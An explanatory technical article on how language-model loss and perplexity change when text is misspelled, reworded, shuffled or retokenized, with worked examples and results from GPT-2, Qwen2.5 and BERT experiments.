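# How the loss of language models responds to edited text: misspellings, word substitutions, reordering and paraphrase

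## Loss, edits and edit distance

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It learns to do this by adjusting its internal settings to better predict each next piece of text in a large body of writing. The loss of a model on a text measures how badly the model predicts that text. To study what a model has learned, researchers can misspell some words in a text, replace others with synonyms, shuffle the order or rewrite the whole passage, and then measure how much the loss changes. They do this to find out how much the model depends on the exact characters, words and order of a text (its surface form) and how much on what the text means.

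The two are hard to pull apart, because loss by construction measures the prediction of exact wording.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer usually cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a sample of text, and common strings get their own token while rarer ones are split into pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer may keep whole and another may cut into "dog" and "s". A tokenizer that learned from web pages may have a single token for "teh", because people often mistype "the" that way.

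The model then goes through the tokens from left to right. At each position it gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* and *x<sub><t</sub>* is everything before it. Lower loss means better predictions. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 1/2 adds 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 adds 4.61.

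Suppose each word in "The cat sat on the mat" is one token, and a model gives the six words, in order, the probabilities 0.05, 0.01, 0.10, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20. Their negative logarithms are 3.00, 4.61, 2.30, 0.69, 0.51 and 1.61, which add up to 12.72. Dividing by six gives a loss of 2.12. All the probabilities for this sentence, here and below, are invented.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e<sup>2.12</sup> or about 8.3. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* explain it as a branching factor, the number of choices at a typical step. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every correct word a probability of 1, and *V* if it spreads probability evenly over *V* words. On the cat sentence, the invented model does about as well as guessing among eight equally likely words at each step.

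### Edit distance and meaning

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the usual measure of how much an edit changes a text. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. The sequences can consist of characters, words or tokens, and the distance depends on the unit.

Edit distance does not track meaning. "The mat sat on the cat" is two word substitutions away from "The cat sat on the mat", and it describes a different and stranger event. "On the mat sat the cat" describes the original event, yet it is five word edits away. (That count treats "The" and "the" as different words; without regard to capitals it is four, still twice the distance of the swap.)

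The examples below show the same mismatch across the main kinds of edit. The character, word and order edits come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021), which applied them to questions from a standard test set. The paraphrase comes from *Don't Take It Literally* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Distances are counted in words, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

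| Kind of edit | Original | Edited | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character (neighbouring key) | Who is the Prime Minister of Canada? | Who is the Prime Monister of Canada? | 1 |
| Word (negation) | What planet is known as the "red" planet? | the same question with "not" before "known" | 1 |
| Word (synonyms) | What precious stone is a form of pure carbon? | the same question with "valued rock" in place of "precious stone" | 2 |
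| Order | What is the most common eye color? | What is the common most color eye? | 3 |
| Syntax (active to passive) | The dog chased the cat. | The cat was chased by the dog. | 4 |
| Paraphrase | a cat is on the red blanket | on the red blanket there is a cat | 7 |

The negation reverses the question's meaning at distance 1, while the paraphrase keeps essentially the same meaning but is seven edits away from a seven-word sentence. In the synonym pair, a program picked "valued rock" from a dictionary of synonyms, though hardly anyone would use that phrase for a diamond. Automatic "meaning-preserving" edits often preserve meaning only loosely, and Moradi and Samwald therefore advise checking word-level edits before using them to test a model.

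Experimenters usually set the edit rate, the share of characters, words or tokens they change, and the edit distance follows from it. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a rate of 30% means that each character or token has a 30% chance of being replaced. For shuffling, it means that the order is scrambled within one window covering about 30% of the text. The same rate can therefore do different amounts of damage depending on the type of edit. At a character rate of 10%, a five-letter word has a 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, chance of staying unchanged, so about four in ten such words contain an error, whereas a word rate of 10% changes one word in ten.

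### Editing what a model reads and editing what it learns from

Edits can be made at evaluation time, to text given to a trained model, or at training time, to the text a model learns from. Liu and colleagues did both. They shuffled, repeated or blanked out words in reference translations and measured an already trained translation model's loss on the results. In a separate experiment, they added the same kinds of noise to the training data of a German-to-English translator and tested it against clean translations.

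The two designs measure different things. An evaluation-time edit shows how far a text departs from what the model learned to predict in training, and a large effect may mean only that the model has rarely seen such text. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured how far random character errors shift the next-token probabilities of a group of language models, on a scale from 0 (no shift) to 0.69. With errors in 10% of characters, the average shift was 0.30, and it fell to 0.17 after some further training on noisy text. The models could evidently cope with misspellings better than the first measurement suggested. Evaluation-time results are therefore weak evidence about what a model can learn from altered text, and claims about this must rest mainly on training-time experiments.

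### Two parts of a rise in loss

When a trained model reads an edited text, the loss changes in two places. The edited tokens are themselves more or less probable than the ones they replaced. And the untouched tokens that come later may be harder to predict, because the model now predicts them from a damaged context. Tokens before the first edit contribute nothing, since the model reads from left to right. If each edit replaces one token by one other, the rise in the total loss (the sum before division by *T*) is

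$$\sum_{\text{edited}} \left[\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \ln p(\tilde{x}_t \mid \tilde{x}_{<t})\right] \;+\; \sum_{\text{untouched}} \left[\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \ln p(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_{<t})\right]$$

where the tilde marks the edited text.

Suppose a typist hits "y" instead of its neighbour "t" and produces "The cat say on the mat". All six words are still single tokens. With invented probabilities again:

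| Original word | Probability | −ln *p* | Edited text | Probability | −ln *p* | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 | The | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |
| cat | 0.01 | 4.61 | cat | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
| sat | 0.10 | 2.30 | **say** | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 5.30 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.69 | on | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.51 | the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| mat | 0.20 | 1.61 | mat | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.29 |
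| Total (before rounding) | | 12.72 | | | 19.40 | 6.68 |

The loss per token rises from 2.12 to 3.23 and the perplexity from 8.3 to 25. The total loss rises by 6.68, and about four fifths of that, 5.30, comes from the word "say". The other 1.39 comes from worse predictions of "on", "the" and "mat".

With only one edit, the increase in loss splits cleanly into the improbability of the edited token and the effect of the damaged context on later tokens. When 30% of tokens are edited, nearly every edited token follows earlier edits, so its own loss already includes some effect of damaged context. Experimenters who want to separate the two effects do better to edit one stretch of text and measure the loss on a later, unedited stretch.

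### Why a rise in loss does not prove dependence on wording

A reader who understands the cat sentence completely would recognise "say" as a slip for "sat" and predict "on the mat" exactly as before. This would remove the 1.39 of added loss on the later words. The 5.30 added at "say" itself would remain, because the word was unlikely at that point and an accurate forecast had to give it a low probability. The loss per token would still rise from 2.12 to 3.00. In carefully proofread text, where slips are rarer, the accurate probability of "say" would be even lower, so a better model of such text could show a larger rise.

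Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, prove a general result that covers this case. A score is strictly proper if, whatever the true probabilities are, the forecast that matches them gets a strictly better expected score than every other forecast. The logarithmic loss is strictly proper. Now take two models that give each meaning the same total probability but divide it differently among the wordings that express it. A score that depended on meaning alone would have to rate them equally. But if real writers choose their wordings as the first model predicts, a strictly proper score must rate the first model higher. No score can therefore do both. (Their proof concerns responses to a prompt and the outcomes those responses reach, such as the answer option that a response selects. Meanings can take the place of outcomes wherever two or more texts share one.)

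Liu and colleagues treat the same property as a fault. Cross-entropy, as this loss is called in model training, gives no credit to a translation such as "on the red blanket there is a cat" when the reference reads "a cat is on the red blanket". In their test on damaged references, it rose steeply after a few edits. Their replacement, which matches short runs of reference words anywhere in the output, rose far more slowly. Their complaint is fair for training a translator on noisy data. But the steep rise is not evidence about whether the translator understood the sentence, because it would occur with a perfect translator too.

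The same caution applies to a whole paraphrase, because its loss depends on how common its phrasing is. A paraphrase in plain words can have a lower loss than an ornate original.

Better evidence comes from holding the predicted words fixed and changing only what precedes them. Let the cat sentence continue with "Underneath was the mat", and measure the loss on the last word alone, after each of three openings:

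- "The cat sat on the mat", the original.
- "On the mat sat the cat", five edits away with the same meaning.
- "The mat sat on the cat", two edits away with a different meaning. Here the thing underneath is the cat.

If a model's predictions follow the meaning, the loss on "mat" should stay about the same after the reordered opening and go up after the swapped one. If they depend on closeness to the original string, the loss should rise more after the reordered opening, which is five edits away. If they depend only on which words have occurred, the loss should hardly differ, since all three openings contain the same six words. One item isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart, because the openings differ in other ways. For example, they end in different nouns, and a model may give more weight to the last noun it read. An experiment needs many such items, with both edits that keep the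 meaning and edits of similar size that change it. It can also train the model on edited contexts before measuring the loss. This measures the usable information in a context, which is the reduction in loss that a model of that kind can learn to get from it.

### Retokenization

So far each edit has replaced one token by one other token. Real misspellings seldom do. A tokenizer that has a token for "doctor" is unlikely to have one for a misspelling such as "doctro", and it will cut the misspelled word into fragments. This change in the cutting is retokenization. (The term has a second use: *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) applies it to cutting the *same* text into different tokens, and contrasts that with typos, which change the visible text.)

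Tao and colleagues measured how many tokens each edit changes, using five families of tokenizer. At an edit rate of 10%, substituting one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. A given rate also produces more character edits than word edits, so the token edit distance for the whole text was 6 to 10 times as large with character errors as with deleted words. When they grouped the same number of corrupted characters into runs of twelve, the distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36 because the errors affected fewer words.

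Part of the harm that a typo does to a model thus comes from its tokenizer. Tao and colleagues tested this with models that turn a sentence into a list of numbers representing its content. They trained four with the same recipe, three that read pieces of words and one that reads single characters and so avoids retokenization. With 10% of characters wrong, the character-level model kept 70% of its score on a test of sentence similarity, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When words were deleted instead, all four did about equally well. But even among edits that changed equal numbers of tokens, word edits moved these representations about three times as far as character edits, as one would expect if losing a word removes more content than misspelling it.

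### Loss per token and loss per byte

Retokenization also makes losses per token hard to compare, because the loss per token is an average and the edit changes the number of tokens. As an invented example, suppose a 20-character stretch of text consists of four tokens with a total loss of 16, or 4.0 per token, and misspellings break it into twelve fragments with a total loss of 36. The text has become more than twice as hard to predict, but the loss per token has fallen to 3.0, because the later fragments of a broken word are often easy to guess from the earlier ones. This pattern may also occur in practice. Chan and colleagues found that the loss per token of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell from 7.2 to 6.7 as random character errors increased from 30% to 50%. They don't explain the drop, but easily guessed fragments are a plausible cause.

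Comparisons between models with different tokenizers have the same problem. In *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026), a new tokenizer lowered a model's perplexity on held-out text by 13.2%. But it also split the text into slightly more tokens, 0.443 per character instead of 0.436, so the model had slightly less text to predict per token. Measured per character, the improvement was 1.0%.

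The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer, namely its length in characters or in bytes. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one, and many other characters take several.) The conversion is simple:

$$\text{loss per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}} \times \text{loss per token}$$

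Many papers, including *Byte Language Models* (2026), also divide by ln 2 to convert the result to bits per byte. "The cat sat on the mat" has 22 bytes including spaces, so its total loss of 12.72 is 0.58 per byte, or 0.83 bits per byte. In the example of the broken words, the loss per byte rises from 0.8 to 1.8, as it should.

Loss per byte does not make different tokenizers fully comparable. Schaeffer and Koyejo show this with untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. None of these models has learned anything, so a neutral measure would give them all the same score. Their loss per byte differs because a tokenizer's vocabulary already reflects which strings are common. On English web text, the loss is lowest for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and it differs by 0.88 bits per byte between two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000.

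That objection is weaker when the same model, with the same tokenizer, scores a text before and after an edit. But if the edit deletes or adds words, the number of bytes changes too, and the average again mixes a change in difficulty with a change in the amount of text. Measuring the loss only on the words that the edit left alone avoids this. Most tokenizers split text at spaces first, so an untouched word normally keeps its tokens, and the two sums cover the same tokens.

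## Six kinds of edit applied to the same Wikipedia text

It is hard to compare the effect of typos in one set of texts with the effect of synonyms in another, so Chan and colleagues applied six kinds of edit to the same 300 passages and measured the loss of six models on the results. A good part of the apparent ranking of edits in their figures, from mild to severe, comes from how they counted the edits and averaged the loss.

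### The edits and the models

The passages come from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and are each at least 128 tokens long. The six models are the four sizes of GPT-2 and two small models from Qwen2.5, a family that Alibaba released in 2024. None has more than about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by 2026 standards. Because the text comes from one source and the models are all small, the results may not carry over to other kinds of writing or larger models.

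The six edits are:

- **Random characters:** characters turn into random letters, digits or punctuation marks.
- **Typos:** selected characters turn into a neighbouring key on the keyboard.
- **Random tokens:** tokens give way to others drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary.
- **Random words:** the same with whole words, but the replacements are vocabulary tokens made up of letters.
- **Synonyms:** selected words give way to synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense.
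- **Shuffling:** the tokens inside one window of the passage change places at random.

### Loss by kind and rate of edit

On the unedited passages the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.917, a perplexity of about 50. The short passages probably account for some of this, since the first tokens of a passage have little before them to go on. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large collection of training text, reports that later tokens have lower perplexity for this reason. After the edits, the same model's loss was:

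| Edit | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 4.212 | 5.427 | 6.069 |
| Shuffling | 4.372 | 6.016 | 6.929 |
| Random words | 4.674 | 7.376 | 8.561 |
| Random tokens | 4.806 | 8.569 | 10.238 |
| Typos | 5.908 | 7.194 | 6.963 |
| Random characters | 6.096 | 7.213 | 6.732 |

Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely options per token, rises from 50 to 67 with synonyms at a 5% rate, to 444 with random characters at the same rate, and to about 28,000 with random tokens at a 50% rate. The standard deviation of the loss between passages is at most 1.1, so with 300 passages the standard error of each average is at most about 0.06. Shuffling produces the most variation between passages.

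The comparison between synonyms and random words bears most directly on wording and meaning. At the same nominal rate, replacing words with synonyms raised the loss by 0.30, while replacing them with random words raised it by 0.76. At 50%, the rises were 2.15 and 4.64. Synonyms raised the loss less than half as much in both cases, but preserved meaning may not explain the whole difference. A synonym usually has the right part of speech and suits the topic, which makes it a more probable token even apart from its meaning. The synonym edit may also have changed fewer words than its rate suggests, because words like "of" and "the" have no synonyms in WordNet.

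These losses include the edited tokens, so the table alone cannot separate how improbable the edits are from how much they worsen later predictions.

### Equal rates are not equal damage

Random character errors at a 5% rate raised the loss by 2.18, nearly three times as much as random word replacements at the same rate. But at that rate, about 23% of five-letter words contain a character error (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 0.226), roughly four and a half times the share of words that the word edit replaced.

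A fairer comparison would replace 23% of the words too. Chan and colleagues did not test that rate, but a straight line between their results at 5% and 30% gives an estimate:

| Edit, with about 23% of words changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Synonyms (interpolated) | 5.07 |
| Typos (measured at 5% of characters) | 5.91 |
| Random characters (measured at 5% of characters) | 6.10 |
| Random words (interpolated) | 6.58 |

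By this count, the ranking of character edits and word edits is reversed. A misspelled word raises the loss less than a wrong word but more than a synonym.

The estimate is rough, partly because real words vary in length. At this rate a two-letter word has a 10% chance of an error and a ten-letter word has a 40% chance, so the errors fall mainly on long words, which tend to be rarer and more informative. A random character can also replace a space and join two words. Counting one space with each word raises the share of damaged words to 26%. The straight line probably also understates the loss for random words, because the loss rises fastest at low rates.

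A more serious problem is that character errors break words into fragments, which increases the number of tokens the loss is averaged over. That number very likely grew by more than 8%, enough to give the misspelled passages a higher *total* loss than passages with 23% of their words replaced (6.10 × 1.08 is about 6.58). *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) counted about 4.7 characters per token in news and web text, using the tokenizers of four recent models. At that length, a five-letter word with its space takes about 1.3 tokens. If every damaged word gained one token, the passage would have 18% more tokens, and the token counts by Tao and colleagues suggest a gain closer to two per word.

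Misspelled words therefore seem to raise the loss per token less than wrong words do, though they probably raise the total loss of a passage more. By either measure, most of the large gap between the two edits at equal rates comes from the difference in how many words they change.

### Why the loss on misspelled text falls at high rates

As the edit rate rises from 30% to 50%, the loss falls from 7.21 to 6.73 for random characters and from 7.19 to 6.96 for typos. *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently* (emilyzfliu, 2026), an earlier write-up by one of the study's authors, attributes the uneven changes in loss to retokenization.

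How this would lower the average has to be inferred, but the details are consistent. At a 30% rate, 17% of five-letter words remain intact, and at 50%, only 3% do. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) describes a badly damaged word as reaching the model as a run of fragments, nearly one per character. There are only about 70 letters, digits and common punctuation marks, so even a blind guess among them has a loss of about ln 70, or 4.2, per character, compared with 10.8 for a blind guess among all of GPT-2's tokens. As the passage breaks into single characters, the model has to make more guesses, but each one is easier.

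If this is right, the total loss kept rising while the loss per token fell. For random characters, that would require only 7% more tokens at the 50% rate than at the 30% rate, and for typos about 3% more. Measuring loss per byte would settle the question.

### Random tokens and uniform guessing

The highest loss in the table, 10.238 for random tokens at 50%, is slightly below the loss from uniform guessing. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens (*Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion*, 2024), so guessing uniformly among them, as in the untrained models of Schaeffer and Koyejo, gives a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.82.

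It is tempting to conclude that the damaged text left GPT-2 hardly better off than a model that has learned nothing. But the average covers two very different groups of tokens. Half of them are random, and no model can predict those. If a token comes from a uniform draw over *V* possibilities, then whatever probabilities *p*(*t*) a model assigns, its expected loss on that token is at least ln *V*:

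$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V} -\ln p(t) \;\ge\; \ln V$$

The two sides are equal only if the model spreads its probability evenly. Giving some tokens more probability leaves less for others, and when tokens are drawn uniformly, the logarithm makes the added loss on the less likely tokens outweigh the reduction on the favoured ones. A model that puts most of its probability on ordinary English will therefore have a loss above 10.82 on random tokens, and its loss will rise as its predictions become more concentrated.

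This allows a partial separation of the two effects that the table mixes together. Multiplying 10.82 by the edit rate gives the least that the random tokens can have contributed to the average. The rest is the most that the untouched tokens can have contributed:

| Rate | Measured loss | Least contribution of random tokens | Highest possible loss per untouched token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.81 | 0.54 | 4.49 |
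| 30% | 8.57 | 3.25 | 7.60 |
| 50% | 10.24 | 5.41 | 9.65 |

Before the edit, the replaced tokens had an average loss of about 3.92, like the rest of the passage. Their rise to at least 10.82 accounts for at least 39% of the increase in loss at the 5% rate, 45% at the 30% rate and 55% at the 50% rate. This part of the increase would occur with any model, even one that predicted the surviving words as well as before. The true shares are probably higher, because GPT-2 assigns more probability to ordinary English than to random tokens. These figures therefore give only an upper limit on how much of the increase came from the surviving words.

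The same argument helps explain why random words raise the loss less than random tokens at every rate. Random words come only from tokens made up of letters, which excludes most of the symbols and odd fragments to which GPT-2 would assign the lowest probability in an encyclopedia.

The loss can also exceed 10.82, because a model can give the actual token a lower probability than uniform guessing would. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats uniform guessing as the baseline for perplexity and a probability of zero for the actual token as the worst case, in which the loss is infinite.

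### Chosen against random substitutions

Chan and colleagues raised the smallest GPT-2's loss above that baseline by choosing replacement tokens to increase it as much as possible. Their method was modelled on HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's own gradients (estimates of how the loss would respond to small changes in the input). For each randomly selected position, the program estimated which 50 tokens would raise the loss most, tried each of them, and kept the one that raised it most, if any did. As a control, the researchers put random tokens into the same positions.

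| Model | Random, 5% | Chosen, 5% | Random, 30% | Chosen, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 | 5.07 | 8.41 | 9.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 | 5.03 | 8.35 | 10.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 8.87 | 10.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

The chosen tokens raised the loss more in every case. On the smallest GPT-2 at the 30% rate, the loss reached 11.03. This is a perplexity of about 62,000, higher than the 50,257 that uniform guessing over the model's 50,257-token vocabulary would give.

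Both edits remove the same original tokens, and therefore the same information, so the difference of 2.5 must come from what they insert. This is good evidence that a rise in loss does not measure how much content an edit destroys. Some of the extra loss falls on the chosen tokens, since the program was free to pick very improbable ones, and some may come from worsening the model's predictions of the tokens that follow, but the researchers report only the total.

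Most of the attack's strength came from trying many candidate tokens, since the gradients alone were a rather poor guide. At the 30% rate, the loss was 8.52 with random tokens, 8.91 when the program tried only the token that the gradients ranked highest, and 11.65 when it tried a shortlist of 100.

### Model size and model family

Within both families, larger models had lower losses on randomly damaged text, but size helped less as the damage grew. With random tokens, GPT-2 XL's loss was 0.52 lower than the smallest GPT-2's at the 5% rate but only 0.23 lower at the 30% rate. This is roughly as expected, because random tokens are unpredictable at any model size, and more damage leaves less intact text where a larger model can use its extra knowledge. These figures don't show that larger models are less sensitive to edits, since larger models normally have a lower loss on clean text too.

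To compare the families, Chan and colleagues averaged over the models in each and subtracted the clean loss. GPT-2's clean loss was 0.592 higher than Qwen's. The table shows how much more GPT-2's loss rose than Qwen's, so that a negative number means a larger rise for Qwen:

| Edit | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | −0.020 | −0.042 | −0.070 |
| Shuffling | +0.108 | +0.299 | +0.263 |
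| Random words | −0.053 | −0.135 | −0.236 |
| Random tokens | −0.154 | −0.860 | −1.302 |
| Typos | +0.096 | −0.519 | −0.822 |
| Random characters | +0.052 | −0.695 | −0.962 |

With random tokens at the 5% rate, GPT-2's loss is 0.438 higher than the other model's, but it was 0.592 higher on the unedited text, so the edits raised GPT-2's loss by less. The researchers calculated these adjusted gaps from rounded averages and give no margins of error, so the smallest gaps may not reflect real differences.

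They list vocabulary size among several possible explanations that they did not test. For random tokens, the lower limit of ln *V* allows a rough test. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens. Uniform guessing over all of them gives a loss of 11.93, which is 1.10 more than for GPT-2. If a share *p* of the tokens is random, this difference alone should make Qwen's loss rise by 1.10*p* more than GPT-2's, or by 0.06, 0.33 and 0.55 at the three rates. The measured gaps are 0.15, 0.86 and 1.30, so by this estimate vocabulary size explains about two fifths of each gap.

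Qwen's lower starting loss explains another part of the gaps. On the tokens that the edit replaced, Qwen's loss had been 0.59 lower per token than GPT-2's, so it had 0.59 further to rise. Including this difference brings the predicted gaps to 0.08, 0.51 and 0.85, or 55% to 65% of the measured ones. The calculation assumes that the two families exceed the minimum loss on random tokens by equal amounts, but Qwen probably exceeds it by more. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which covers an earlier generation whose tokenizer Qwen2.5 kept, describes expanding the vocabulary with common Chinese characters and words, and with words from other languages. A random draw will often put one of these into an English article, where a good model should give it a very low probability.

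The other edits only partly support the explanation. Shuffling adds no new tokens, so a large vocabulary should not put Qwen at a disadvantage, and GPT-2's loss did rise more. The explanation fits random characters less well. They come from the same small set for both families, yet Qwen's loss rose by 0.70 more at the 30% rate. The two tokenizers may split damaged words into different numbers of tokens, which would distort a per-token comparison.

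Tao and colleagues measured the shift in next-token probabilities, which does not depend on the number of tokens in the text. With errors in 10% of characters, the shift was 0.33 for GPT-2 XL and 0.29 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of about the same size. This measure reverses the ranking of the two families, at least for mild damage, so neither is clearly more robust.

### Generated text, internal states and attention heads

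Chan and colleagues also had the models generate text from the clean and the edited passages and measured the edit distance between the two outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. For the smallest GPT-2 at the 30% rate, random characters changed the output most (0.88), followed by typos (0.80), random tokens (0.58), random words (0.57), synonyms (0.42) and shuffling (0.39). At that rate, random tokens raised the loss most, well ahead of random characters.

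The two orders most likely differ because the generated text does not include the edited tokens. A random token itself adds at least 10.8 to the total loss, but it affects the output only by changing what the model predicts next. Random tokens and random words therefore differ by 1.2 in loss but hardly at all in their effect on the output. Character errors disturb far more of the token sequence, and the fragments they create lower the average loss without making the passage more useful as context. The shuffling window usually leaves the end of the passage intact, and generation continues from there.

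The researchers then compared the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each of its 12 layers. Misspelled passages produced the states least like those for clean text, while the states for shuffled passages stayed relatively close. The figures for misspellings are hard to interpret because the comparison matches tokens by position. Once a misspelled word breaks into fragments, the tokens after it no longer line up with those of the original, and unrelated pieces of text are compared.

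Random tokens and shuffling keep the positions aligned, so their results are clearer. In emilyzfliu's earlier experiments, the similarity between clean and edited states at a 50% rate was about 0.80 to 0.85 for shuffling and 0.60 to 0.70 for random tokens, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. With random tokens, similarity dropped most around layers 6 and 7. The early layers changed less, and the effect of the wrong tokens grew as later layers combined information from across the passage.

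Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the smallest GPT-2 has 144 of them. Chan and colleagues ran the model on edited text while restoring the output of one head at a time to its value on clean text. Restoring a head tended to recover more of the lost performance when the head was more prone to copying, that is, raising the probability of the tokens it attends to. The rank correlation between copying and recovered loss was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. In a separate analysis that used one average per head and controlled for the head's layer and overall output strength, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.51. The researchers caution that this does not show that copying itself is the cause.

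emilyzfliu switched off the heads whose attention had changed most under each edit, and the results differed between edits. With random characters, switching off either of two heads in the last layer brought the output closer to the clean version, so these heads had apparently been passing on the effect of the edit. With shuffled text, switching off the selected heads mostly moved the output further from the clean version, which suggests that they had been reducing the effect of the shuffling. With random tokens, switching off any single head made little difference. The experiment covered only a few heads.

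## Misspelled and scrambled words

A typo changes both a word's letters and the tokens the word is split into. GPT-2's losses on misspelled Wikipedia text reflect both effects combined. Researchers have separated them by changing the tokens while keeping the letters the same, and by testing models that read characters or bytes directly.

### From one wrong letter to several wrong tokens

Most current models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, describe as follows. A program starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token. To cut a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. With an invented list of five merges, this is what happens to "doctor" and to a typist's "doctro":

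| Merge | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | d · o · c · t · o · r | d · o · c · t · r · o |
| o + r | d · o · c · t · or | d · o · c · t · r · o |
| t + or | d · o · c · tor | d · o · c · t · r · o |
| d + o | do · c · tor | do · c · t · r · o |
| do + c | doc · tor | doc · t · r · o |
| doc + tor | doctor | doc · t · r · o |

The swapped letters block three of the five merges, so the model gets four tokens instead of one. For each token, it looks up a list of numbers learned in training. The list for "doctor" reflects every sentence about doctors in the training text, while the lists for "t", "r" and "o" contain almost no information about medicine. The model has to infer the word from the pieces and the surrounding sentence.

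The pieces are also hard to predict. In training, the tokenizer always turned "doctor" into a single token, so the model never saw "doc" followed by "t" in that word. It can therefore learn to give almost no probability to continuations that spell "doctor" after the token "doc".

A real example comes from Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, who sorted the inner letters of words alphabetically and built a separate tokenizer for the result:

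| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Before people complain they should remember | before · people · compl · ain · they · should · rem · ember |
| Before pelope cailmopn tehy shloud rbeeemmr | before · pelope · cailm · opn · tehy · shloud · rbee · em · mr |

The scrambled text needs only one more token than the original because this tokenizer was trained on scrambled text and has whole tokens for "pelope", "tehy" and "shloud". A tokenizer trained on ordinary English would very likely split them into smaller pieces. Whether a misspelling is split depends as much on the tokenizer's training text as on the misspelling.

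Tao and colleagues found further evidence of this in nine sentence models. With random character errors, the spread of the models' scores (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 14.2%. The spread was smaller among models that shared a tokenizer, at 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. Deleting words leaves the other tokens intact, and the spread across all nine models was then only 2.2%.

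### Scrambled inner letters

People can read words with jumbled inner letters, though somewhat more slowly or less accurately. Sperduti and Moreo asked how much information the jumbling destroys. They kept the first and last letter of each word and sorted the rest alphabetically, so that "form" and "from" both become "form". In a harsher version, they sorted all the letters, which makes "listen" and "silent" identical.

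They applied both to the 1,094,782 distinct word forms in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English. Sorting the inner letters made 1,372 words ambiguous, or 0.12% of the vocabulary, and sorting all the letters made 13,904 ambiguous, or 1.27%. These percentages count each word form once, however often it occurs, so they understate how much of the text is ambiguous. When only the inner letters are sorted, the ambiguous words occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, which is 2.5% of running text. When all the letters are sorted, the average is 2,567 and the total is about 36 million, over a third of the corpus. Most of these occurrences are of short, common words, such as "who", which has the same letters as "how", and "with", which has the same letters as "whit".

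Context usually resolves the ambiguity. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out each ambiguous word and had BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, choose among the candidates. It preferred the right word in 96.6% of cases in the milder version and 97.0% in the harsher one. Some of these choices are trivial, since "with" is more likely than "whit" almost anywhere. But BERT also did well in more telling cases, where the right answer is the rarer word. It picked "cloud" over "could" 99.9% of the time and "form" over "from" 99.7%. It did badly when both words suit the same sentences, and correctly chose "spectre" over "sceptre" only 39% of the time. These results are somewhat optimistic for scrambled text, because the rest of each sentence was spelled correctly.

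They then trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, one on ordinary text and one on each kind of sorted text. (For training, they left words of up to three letters alone, which removes much of the ambiguity in the harsher version.) On GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, the averages after 500,000 training steps were:

| Training text | Average score | Score on judging grammar |
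|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.712 | 0.195 |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.106 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.072 |

With four times as many steps, the model for sorted inner letters reached 0.709, while the model for fully sorted words stayed at 0.694. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that sorting all the letters destroys some information, while sorting only the inner letters hides information without destroying it. The model for sorted inner letters nearly matched the one for ordinary text, but the comparison favors the scrambled model because the ordinary model stopped at 500,000 steps.

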